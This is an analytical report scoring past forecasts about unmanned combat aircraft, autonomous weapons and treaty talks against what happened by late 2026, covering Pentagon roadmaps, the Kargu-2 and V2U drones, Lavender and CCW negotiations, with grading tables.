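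Some officials responsible for buying the drones doubted that they would be cheaper. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior air force acquisition officer, said that if an aircraft was big enough to hold a person, the air force's analysis favoured putting one in. He called removing the pilot "a wash", because it saves the weight and cost of the ejection seat and displays but means the air force has to pay for secure communications.

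Figures in the 2002 roadmap partly support him. Leaving out one pilot would save about 3,000 pounds of weight, worth $4.5 million at the usual $1,500 per pound, but some of that saving would go on a ground control station and its links. Flight-critical software cost at least $500 per line, and a fighter's flight controls could need more than a million lines, or over $500 million in total, although a crewed fighter needs much of this software too. The officials expected larger savings from training, because ground crews could practise in simulators while most of the aircraft stayed in storage.

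For each type of mission, the 2005 roadmap also gave a five-year window in which drones would take it on.

| Window | Mission | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–10 | Relaying communications | In use over Afghanistan by 2011 |
| 2005–10 | Attacking or jamming air defences | No unmanned combat jet in service |
| 2010–15 | Collecting signals intelligence | In service in 2011 |
| 2010–15 | Maritime patrol | Triton drone in service in 2023; a demonstrator had flown patrols since 2009 |
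| 2010–15 | Penetrating strike | No unmanned combat jet in service |
| 2015–20 | Refuelling other aircraft | A prototype refuelled a fighter in 2021 |
| 2020–25 | Air combat | Drones in testing and early production |
| 2025–30 | Airlift | Open |

The drones that carried sensors and radios arrived roughly on time or a few years late, but the combat jets didn't arrive at all. Officials had recognized this difference, writing that progress in delivering weapons depended on more autonomy because those missions involve many decisions in a short time. They still scheduled the first of those missions for 2010 at the latest.

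### Forecasts from 2009 to 2018

In 2009 the air force looked much further ahead in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. Its planners expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring decisions made by machines. They thought that by 2047 computers might shorten the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to microseconds. But political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before machines could make lethal decisions.

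Werner Dahm, the air force's chief scientist, set a nearer date in *Technology Horizons* (2010), writing that by 2030 "humans will have become the weakest component in a wide array of systems". Engineers could already build more autonomy than the air force could certify, he argued, because nobody had a good way to show that highly autonomous software would behave safely. He considered this a bigger obstacle than computing power. His diagnosis was better than the 2002 roadmap's, and it fits the lack of trust that the Defense Science Board found in 2012.

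Dogfighting provides some early evidence for Dahm's forecast. In August 2020 a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, though the program had an unfair advantage because it had exact data on its opponent's position. In 2023 AI software flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. But Dahm's "wide array" covers much more than dogfights, and he didn't specify how many systems would be enough.

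*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note of March 2011, reported a consensus that artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, was between 5 and 15 years away (2016 to 2026). It also forecast fully autonomous swarms by 2025. The ministry's standard for autonomy was higher than the Pentagon's, since it required a system to understand what its commander wanted to achieve. Language models, which can interpret general instructions in ordinary words, appeared within the forecast period. The forecast about artificial intelligence therefore looks good, but the ministry hadn't defined the term precisely enough for us to be sure.

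The forecast about swarms is more doubtful. In October 2016 three American navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones, which flew in formation and made some decisions collectively. The drones were unarmed, and people chose their mission. A swarm at the top of the American scale would do far more, and no armed force had fielded one by the end of 2025.

In April 2015 Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said that the F-35 "should be" and "almost certainly will be" the last manned strike fighter the navy would ever buy or fly. Since he said "should be", he probably wanted to influence the navy's purchases as well as predict them.

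Meanwhile, the Pentagon was becoming vaguer about dates. In its 2002 roadmap, it said it would "probably" be operating drones to suppress air defences by 2012. After it had combined its plans for air, land and sea drones, Weatherington said in Gilmore's *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* that research "may one day produce" thinking drones for this mission. A later edition of the roadmap, described in Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018), began with collision avoidance, followed by "robotic wingmen" to accompany piloted aircraft and "eventually" nearly full autonomy. That last forecast has no date, so it can't be scored, but the air force went on to build the wingmen.

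### From the X-45 to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Pentagon merged the air force and navy programmes in fiscal 2004 as the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems. By the end of that year the X-45A had delivered a weapon and flown in coordination with a second aircraft, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In 2006 the Pentagon cancelled the programme. The air force turned to a new long-range bomber, while the navy kept a demonstration project for its carriers. The cancellation had more to do with what the two services wanted than with the basic technology, which had passed its early tests.

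The navy's X-47B demonstrator did what its engineers had promised. In May 2013 it took off from the carrier *George H.W. Bush*, and that July it landed on the same ship, one of the hardest tasks in aviation. It refuelled in flight in April 2015, a week after Mabus's speech. But the X-47B never carried weapons. In February 2016, less than a year after Mabus predicted the end of the manned strike fighter, the navy replaced the planned follow-on, a carrier drone for surveillance and strike, with a tanker drone. The tanker, Boeing's MQ-25, would take over refuelling from crewed fighters and free them for combat.

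The air force returned to combat drones with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from the crews. In June 2026 it awarded the first production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It bought the software that flies the missions under separate contracts (D'Urso 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). This follows the Defense Science Board's recommendation to separate autonomy software from the aircraft, so that the services could upgrade the software without building new aircraft.

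By the end of July, Anduril's Ohio factory had completed its first Fury and General Atomics had started building its FQ-42A (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). The air force now wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft*), and General Atomics has brought in a Boeing subsidiary to help it meet the demand (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*). The air force was still testing in early December. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) describes a prototype firing an air-to-air missile.

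The air force still plans to fly crewed fighters. In March 2025 it chose Boeing to build the F-47, which will fly with the drones, and the navy has been planning its own crewed fighter, the F/A-XX. The 2005 roadmap predicted that drones would start replacing the F-22, an earlier crewed fighter, between 2025 and 2030.

### Predators and Reapers

While the unmanned combat jets fell behind schedule, the fleet of remotely piloted drones grew faster than the planners expected. In 2002 the air force had 22 Predators in the field. Their larger successor, the Reaper, existed only as two prototypes, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported funding for nine. By 2005 the plan was for 60 Reapers, and the air force eventually bought more than 300, as well as 268 Predators.

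These aircraft needed little autonomy. A crew on the ground, often thousands of kilometres away, flew the drone and decided when to fire. Its main advantage was that it could stay in the air for about a day, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq created enormous demand for that endurance. The enemy in those wars could rarely shoot drones down, and the Defense Science Board warned that most of the experience with drones came from such safe conditions.

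In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that the Predator and Reaper could be seen as "just a waypoint" towards fully autonomous systems. The air force still relied on Reapers in 2026, when it announced plans for 500 new drones to succeed them. By then, cheap attack drones in Ukraine had changed warfare more than any aircraft in the roadmaps.

### Score cards

For the 2002 forecast of F-16-size combat drones, the horizon is

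h = 2012 − 2002 = 10

No such aircraft was operational in 2026, so at least 24 years have passed without the event, and

r ≥ 24 / 10 = 2.4

Two kinds of aircraft partly match the forecast. The Reaper carries bombs and has about twice the wingspan of an F-16, but it is slow and much lighter, and it can't do the forecast's main job of attacking air defences. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are fast enough, but they are smaller than an F-16 and were still in testing. Even if the air force declares them operational in 2027, a strict grader could judge them too small. A secret aircraft could also change the grade, though there is no public evidence of one.

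The same reasoning applies to the part of the 2000 law that covers aircraft. Reapers can hit targets very far from their crews, but a deep-strike aircraft has to get through enemy defences, and the American aircraft that do this still have pilots on board.

| Speaker and date | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Congress, 2000: a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | Target | By 2010 | Fielded, United States | No known unmanned aircraft in the deep-strike fleet | Date too early | At least 2.6 |
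| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2002: F-16-size combat drones | Forecast | 2012 | Fielded, United States | Not in service | Date too early | At least 2.4 |
| Same, 2002: combat drone assessed for fielding | Target | Fiscal 2010 | Operational assessment | Programme cancelled in 2006; smaller drones in testing | Date too early | At least 3.0 |
| Same, 2002: carrier combat drone | Target | Before 2015 | Fielded, United States | Carrier trials in 2013, then a turn to tankers | Date too early | At least 2.0 |
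| Same, 2002: terahertz processors | Forecast | 2015–2020 | On sale | About 6 gigahertz; gains came from parallel computing | Wrong in kind | None |
| Same, 2005: carrier combat drone | Target | 2015–2020 | Fielded, United States | Not in service | Date too early | At least 1.4 |
| Same, 2005: combat drones against air defences | Forecast | 2005–2010 | Fielded, United States | Not in service | Date too early | At least 4.2 |
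| Same, 2005: processor with the brain's speed for about $10,000 | Forecast | By 2030 | On sale | On sale by 2025 for less | Met | At most 0.8 |
| Air force Flight Plan, 2009: drones that make combat decisions without human input | Forecast, if leaders allow it | By 2047 | Fielded, United States | Not reached | Open | None yet |
| Dahm, 2010: humans the weakest component in many systems | Forecast | By 2030 | None given | Some evidence from dogfights | Open | None yet |
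| British Ministry of Defence, 2011: artificial intelligence | Forecast | 2016–2026 | None given | Language models in wide use | Cannot be scored; met if language models count | None |
| Same, 2011: fully autonomous swarms | Forecast | By 2025 | Fielded | Limited swarm demonstrated in 2016 | Date too early; met if the demonstration counts | At least 1.1; 0.4 if the demonstration counts |
| Mabus, 2015: F-35 the navy's last manned strike fighter | Forecast and target | None ("ever") | No later purchase | Navy planning a crewed F/A-XX | Open; wrong if the navy buys it | None |

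## Weapons that choose their own targets: the warnings and the outcome

American planners mostly expected robot vehicles and unmanned combat jets too soon. The best-known forecast from people who wanted to ban autonomous weapons, made in 2012, put such weapons 20 to 30 years away. That may have been too late, since by one disputed account an autonomous weapon attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020.

### Sharkey's warnings of 2007 and 2008

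Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was among the first to raise the subject with the general public. In a Guardian article of August 2007, he wrote that the world was sleepwalking towards robots that "decide who, where and when to kill". He warned that because prices were falling, "we may soon see a robot arms race", and he called for international legislation before it was too late.

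In February 2008 he told a defence institute in London that robots might soon replace the suicide bomber as a standard terrorist weapon. In the university's press release, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), he said that a small drone with satellite navigation and an autopilot would cost about £250 to make, and that once armies had robot weapons, others could copy them fairly easily.

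Neither warning gives a year, but Sharkey did predict that robots would be unable to tell friend from foe for at least 50 years, according to TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*. That forecast is still open. In 2008, Scientific American summarised the state of the art by saying that computers couldn't even pick out a cow in a barnyard. Software learned to do that within about a decade. Telling friend from foe is harder, because both armies in Ukraine drive the same Soviet models of tank and a farmer with a rifle can look just like a fighter.

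Sharkey (2012) explained in *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped* that the machines he had meant in 2007 were "robots programmed to independently select targets and kill them". That is close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It also covers at least one weapon that already existed when he wrote, Israel's Harpy, a drone that dives onto radar stations. By August 2009 he was citing the Harpy as an example already in service, according to a forum copy of a report by BBC News (2009).

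### Human Rights Watch in 2012

The most quoted forecast comes from *Losing Humanity*, the report that Human Rights Watch published with a Harvard Law School clinic in November 2012. It says that fully autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years", and attributes this to "some military and robotics experts". In the press release, Human Rights Watch changed "some" to "many" and added that "some think even sooner". The next day, Steve Goose, who ran the organisation's arms division, wrote that sophisticated weapons "may be fielded" within 20 or 30 years, but that cruder ones might be available "in a matter of years not decades" (Human Rights Watch, 2012).

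The forecast has two thresholds, development and fielding, and Goose gave a much earlier date for crude weapons than for sophisticated ones. Anyone who grades only the famous phrase misses the second date.

It isn't clear where the 20 to 30 years came from. The report itself cites earlier dates. An American ground-robot roadmap predicted "full-autonomy packages" by 2020, the British estimate put autonomous swarms at 2025, and Werner Dahm's air force forecast was for 2030. Those dates were 8, 13 and 18 years after the report. Human Rights Watch may have been leaning towards the sceptics, since it also noted that many experts thought weapons with human-level intelligence impossible. It wanted an immediate ban and had every reason to make the danger sound close, but it chose a longer figure than its sources gave.

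Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom the organisation had asked for support, found the figure baffling. He later recalled that his robotics colleagues had said "18 months, tops" (Russell, 2022). In 2015 he told diplomats in Geneva that the components already existed and would not be hard to put together. He argued that although a self-driving car must not make mistakes, a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army because it can always send three.

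### The open letter, *Slaughterbots* and Zeng Yi

In July 2015 Russell and other AI researchers issued an open letter calling for a ban. The copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), the campaign for a treaty, lists 2,981 researchers among the signatories, and the total later passed 34,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The letter makes three claims that need separate grades:

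- Feasibility: deployment of autonomous weapons is "feasible within years, not decades", in practice if not in law.
- Spread: if any major military power pushes ahead, an arms race is "virtually inevitable", and the weapons will become cheap, ubiquitous and "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
- Misuse: it is only a matter of time before they reach the black market, terrorists and dictators, and they are ideal for assassinations and for killing a particular ethnic group.

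The signatories' example of an autonomous weapon was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit set criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions. Governments disagreed about whether such weapons existed. At a UN meeting that year, some said that existing weapons already qualified, while Britain said that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist, according to CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank.

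*Slaughterbots*, a film of nearly eight minutes that Russell initiated, dramatised the third claim. In it, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against the US Congress and against students. According to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), Russell presented the film at the UN in Geneva in November 2017 and warned at the end of the film that the technology already existed. The Russian ambassador replied angrily that such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years".

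Russell was more exact in an interview with Crowder (2017). He said it would take a few months at most to build a single quadcopter that could fly into a building, find a particular person and hand over a rose. He thought a government running a wartime crash programme could mass-produce a miniature, armed version in less than two years.

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, accepted most of the engineering but rejected the plot. Mind Matters (2018) quotes a passage in which he listed four assumptions behind the plot: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments couldn't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote for CNAS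 (2018) that the two sides agreed about what engineers could build but disagreed about how people and institutions would react to it.

The last forecast came from the arms industry. At a defence forum in Beijing in October 2018, Zeng Yi, a senior executive usually identified with the arms maker Norinco, said that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting" and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) reports both statements but describes his employer only as China's third largest defence company. It paraphrases the 2025 prediction, so "commonplace" could be Zeng's word or the translator's.

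### Weapons older than the warnings

The American navy's Phalanx, first installed on a ship in 1980, is one of the old ship-defence guns that the grading leaves out. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and by 2012 its maker had built 890 for the navies of 25 countries. Human Rights Watch called it automatic instead of autonomous, using Sharkey's distinction between automatic machines, which repeat set operations in a structured environment, like a robot arm that paints cars, and autonomous ones, which operate in open and unstructured surroundings. The line is hard to draw in practice, but the Phalanx's targets are easy to identify because little else looks like a missile coming in fast over open water.

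The Harpy is harder to classify. It flies to a patrol area, detects hostile radar and dives onto the source with an explosive warhead. Israel had it in service in the 1990s. No person picks the radar it hits, so it is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Human Rights Watch described how the Harpy works and then listed it among weapons in which "humans still retain control over the decisions to use lethal force", which doesn't follow from the description. A better reason to leave it out would have been that it homes in on radio signals. It can kill a radar crew but can't search for people, and the campaigners were worried about weapons that would target people carrying guns or toy guns.

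In 2010 the South Korean army tested several SGR-1 sentry guns, at $200,000 each, along the border with North Korea. Their heat and motion sensors could detect a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and a soldier in a command centre then decided whether to fire the machine gun or the grenade launcher. The journal of the main professional body for electrical engineers reported in 2007 that the robot also had an automatic mode that let it make this decision itself. According to Sharkey, the South Korean government at first said the same and later removed the statements from its websites. If the mode existed, the gun met the Pentagon's definition two years before Human Rights Watch made its forecast, even if no soldier ever switched it on.

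### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported on a spring 2020 offensive in which the Tripoli government's forces pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that convoys and soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It added that these systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The passage appears in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

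The passage drew little attention until the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported on it two months later, and many retellings then claimed more than the panel had written. The "or" leaves open which weapon hit which target. "Programmed to attack" describes what the drones could do, and an operator may still have flown them. The ICRC case points out that the panel did report significant casualties among Haftar's forces, who were under constant attack from both kinds of system. But the panel did not write that an unsupervised drone had killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary from West Point, makes the same point. Even Russell, a careful writer, said that Kargus had "autonomously" hunted the soldiers, but that word doesn't appear in that part of the panel's sentence.

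The evidence behind the passage was thin too. A footnote attributes it to one confidential source, according to Aviation Week's *UN*. War and the pandemic kept the investigators from the site, so they relied mainly on testimony and social media. The French military site Theatrum Belli asked how anyone could know a drone was flying by itself without equipment to intercept its radio signals, an objection that applies to almost every reported case.

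Libya may therefore be the first use in combat. It is good evidence that an armed force had a drone with an autonomous mode available by 2020, which is enough for the weapon to count as "fielded".

### Who picks the target in Ukraine

By 2026 drones carried out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Ukraine was using hundreds of thousands of them a month. Most were not autonomous weapons. A strike by one small attack drone typically took three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander who made the decision to attack. The larger Shahed-type drones, of which Russia launched about 5,300 in October 2025, mostly fly like cruise missiles to coordinates a person has entered.

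Software took over part of the work because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres, which makes a drone that needs no link very useful. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, gave this explanation in Nextgov's January 2024 article *The Pentagon is already testing tomorrow's AI-powered swarm drones, ships*, which described Ukraine as "the long-feared arrival of autonomous weapons in combat".

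That description runs together three jobs that software can do:

1. In terminal guidance, the pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the software holds the drone on that vehicle even if the picture disappears. Boyer (2025), in *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, an American army analysis, calls this "last-mile navigation".
2. In target recognition, the software marks possible vehicles or soldiers in the video, and the pilot chooses one.
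3. In target selection, the drone searches an area, picks something from a list of target types and attacks it without asking.

Only the third makes a weapon autonomous. The first two were routine in Ukraine by 2026. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, estimated in March 2025 that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Her estimate is for targets that a person had chosen. There seems to be no comparable public figure for drones that choose their own, so nobody outside the armies can say how often those drones hit the right target.

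The evidence that drones have selected their own targets comes from sources with a reason to exaggerate. In October 2023 the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout quadcopter told New Scientist that the drone had attacked Russian vehicles on its own, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with an onboard commercial computer. CSIS regards the V2U as the closest anyone has come to a fully autonomous drone. The developer wants to sell drones and the agency wants to warn allies about Russia's, but both reports fit the incentive that jamming creates to build drones that don't need an operator, and together they are better evidence than the Libyan footnote. Neither report indicates that such attacks were routine, and no army is known to have made them routine by December 2026.

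The celebrated robot assaults don't change this. Boyer describes one in December 2024, when a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with more than 50 unmanned systems and no infantry. The brigade lost two machines to mud and none to enemy fire. People controlled the machines remotely, and soldiers then had to go in and hold the ground.

### Why Lavender is not counted

The Israeli army used software called Lavender in Gaza to pick out suspected militants. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, from interviews with intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. A check of a sample had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would be 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The army denied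 that it used software to identify terrorists and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence.

On either account, Lavender was a decision-support system. An officer approved each name, others located the person and planned the strike, and an aircrew dropped the bomb.

Twenty seconds per name is so little supervision that the system might count as fully autonomous by Human Rights Watch's definition. It would not count even by the broader definition that CSIS proposed in 2026, because people gave the orders. The warnings were about machines that would search for people and kill them, and nearly all were about machines that fly or roll. Hardly anyone predicted that much of the automation would instead go into the office work of drawing up target lists.

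### Three scores for Human Rights Watch

If the Harpy counts as a fully autonomous weapon, the event came before the forecast. The years taken, a, would be negative, so a timing ratio would be meaningless. Human Rights Watch would have been wrong about 2012 when it wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", and there would be no forecast to grade.

Judged by Libya, a = 2020 − 2012 = 8. The forecast gives two horizons, so

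r = 8 / 30 ≈ 0.27 to r = 8 / 20 = 0.4

Readers who distrust the Libyan report can instead use the Saker Scout in 2023, which gives 0.37 to 0.55, or the V2U in 2025, which gives 0.43 to 0.65. The result is below 1 in every case, so the grade doesn't depend on what happened outside Tripoli.

If routine use is the test, the forecast had not come true by December 2026, 14 years after it was made. It stays open until 2032 on its 20-year horizon and 2042 on its 30-year horizon. The ratio of actual to predicted time is so far at least 0.7 for the shorter horizon and at least 0.47 for the longer one.

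The word "within" sets an upper limit, so judged by Libya, the prediction was met as worded. A limit this loose is easy to meet and gives little idea of when to expect the event.

Human Rights Watch probably meant the figure as an estimate rather than a limit, because it added that some experts thought "even sooner", which would be redundant if "within" already covered every earlier date. Russell also took it as an estimate of how long the weapons would take. If it was an estimate, the 30 percent tolerance used for "around" dates allows nothing before 2026, and the right grade is "date too late". This seems the fairer reading of what the public heard. Goose's remark about cruder weapons in "years not decades" still deserves credit, because a small drone that recognises trucks fits that description.

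### The open letter's three claims

The letter's claim about feasibility was right. "Years, not decades" gives no exact date, but ten years is a strict reading and twenty a generous one. The Libyan case came after five years, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.25 to 0.5. The V2U came after ten, which gives 0.5 to 1. The letter claimed only that deployment would be feasible, so even a few drones with a few users are enough to confirm it. The Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years was much less accurate, since the Russian army flew the V2U eight years after he made it.

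The claim about spread has no date, so it can't be scored, but part of it came true in an unexpected form. Small attack drones became cheap and ubiquitous, and armies mass-produced them for human pilots to fly. Russell had thought this impossible at scale. He told Crowder that a group that wanted a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, but "you can't use human pilots" for tens of thousands. Ukraine and Russia trained the pilots to do it. The arms race also looks real. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion. China's Norinco showed a brigade of AI-assisted vehicles, swarming drones and loitering munitions at an airshow in 2024, according to Defense One (2025).

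The claim about misuse also has no date. By December 2026 there was no well-documented case of a terrorist or assassin using a weapon that chose its own victim. There were many attacks of the kind the letter warned of, but people controlled the weapons. In November 2020 assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun that an operator fired over a satellite link. In 2025 a UN commission found that Russian drone pilots had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians around Kherson.

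Scharre's account of non-state groups has held up better than the film. In early 2018, after someone sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre predicted more such attacks. In January 2024, the Houthis in Yemen launched more than 20 drones at once. Sharkey also deserves some credit, since the drones in Syria were cheap and used satellite navigation, much like his £250 example from ten years earlier, though such drones haven't replaced the suicide bomber.

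Supporters of the letter can reply that a warning may prevent what it describes. Russell gives the example of chemical weapons, which a treaty keeps anyone from mass-producing even though the recipes are on the internet. That argument is reasonable in principle but weak here, because governments had not agreed to ban autonomous weapons by December 2026. Softer restraints may have mattered. Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* reports that China's armed robot dogs lock onto a target and then wait for a person's permission to fire, and CSIS thinks Russia got ahead partly because it had fewer ethical and legal limits than Western countries. But the letter can't have caused the main American policy, which dates from 2012, and terrorists don't follow such policies. Russell gives a likelier reason why they haven't used autonomous drones, which is that a pilot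 does the job better in a small attack.

### Score cards

Zeng forecast routine use of lethal autonomous weapons in at least one country, so the Ukraine war is the main test. He was right if the term includes drones with terminal guidance, but wrong by the definition used for grading, though perhaps by only a few years.

Russell's estimate of less than two years depended on a crash programme, and no government is known to have started one.

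| Speaker and date | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, 2007: a robot arms race | Warning | "Soon" | None given | Several countries competing | Cannot be scored | None |
| Sharkey, 2008: robots a standard terrorist weapon | Warning | "May not be long" | Routine use | Many drone attacks, nearly all piloted or pre-programmed | Cannot be scored | None |
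| Sharkey, 2008: robots that tell friend from foe | Forecast | Not before 2058 | Demonstrated | Not reached | Open | None yet |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012, judged by the Harpy | Warning | Within 20 to 30 years | Fielded | In service before the forecast | Cannot be scored | None |
| Same, judged by Libya | Warning | Within 20 to 30 years | Fielded | Drone with an autonomous mode in 2020 | Met; date too late if read as an estimate | 0.27–0.4 |
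| Same, judged by routine use | Warning | Within 20 to 30 years | Routine use | Not reached | Open | At least 0.47–0.7 |
| Open letter, 2015: feasibility | Forecast | "Years, not decades" | Deployment feasible | Libya in 2020; V2U by 2025 | Met | 0.25–1.0 |
| Open letter, 2015: cheap and ubiquitous | Warning | None | Routine use | True of piloted drones | Cannot be scored | None |
| Open letter, 2015: terrorists and assassins | Warning | None | First use | No well-documented case | Cannot be scored | None |
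| Russell, 2017: mass-produced *Slaughterbots* drone | Forecast, given a crash programme | Less than 2 years | Ready to field | No known programme | Cannot be scored | None |
| Russian ambassador, 2017: no such weapons for 25 or 30 years | Forecast | Not before 2042 | Fielded | V2U by 2025; no palm-sized face-hunter | Date too late; open if only the film's drone counts | About 0.3 |
| Zeng, in CNAS, 2018: lethal autonomous weapons commonplace | Forecast | By 2025 | Routine use | Terminal guidance routine, target selection rare | Date too early; met if terminal guidance counts | At least 1.1 |

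## Forecasts of a treaty and of company pledges

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a treaty to ban them but hardly ever predicted when governments would agree to one. Most statements about law that give a date are demands rather than forecasts. The clearest forecast came from two opponents of a ban, and one of the few numerical forecasts was about companies.

### Demands and forecasts

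Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups, took up the demand when it launched in London in April 2013. Some of the coalition's leaders, including the Nobel laureate Jody Williams, had helped to win the 1997 ban on landmines, so they had reason to think a campaign could succeed within a few years. But neither organization predicted a treaty or set a date for one.

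In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expected limits on autonomous weapons to win easy support from states that do little fighting, but to have little effect on the states whose behaviour matters most. They argued that automation would enter weapons step by step, so negotiators would struggle to define which weapons to ban, and armies that benefited from automation would not give it up. They also thought a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if automated weapons turned out to be more precise than the alternatives. They recommended national policies and codes of conduct that would develop gradually.

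The best-known target date for a treaty came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In July 2023 he called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that work without human control and can't be used within the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. Guterres had no power to make states meet the target. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he was still urging states to move towards negotiations.

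### Twelve years of talks

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its members held a first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In December 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met a year later.

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty, but the members did not agree to it. In November 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles instead. According to these, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people can't transfer their responsibility to machines. The principles are not legally binding and do not ban any weapons. A review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate.

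In November 2023 the members gave the experts the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts could draft parts of an agreement but could not decide in advance whether it would be a treaty. The members' annual meeting in 2025, which set the dates for the following year's talks, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the negotiations.

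Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both. On October 29, 2026 the assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft that called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. These figures come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents. Such resolutions show how many governments support a treaty but don't oblige any to sign one.

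The experts finished their elements in September 2026. These describe an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, and leave out attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and time. Under them, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. They hadn't agreed to ban weapons that target people, or even weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although the second ban had wide support.

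### The agreement of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from November 16, 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. They had several timetables to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal for a treaty. Løvold (2026) reported before the conference, in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of its committees, had then proposed allowing an extra year for the talks.

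| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Document of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

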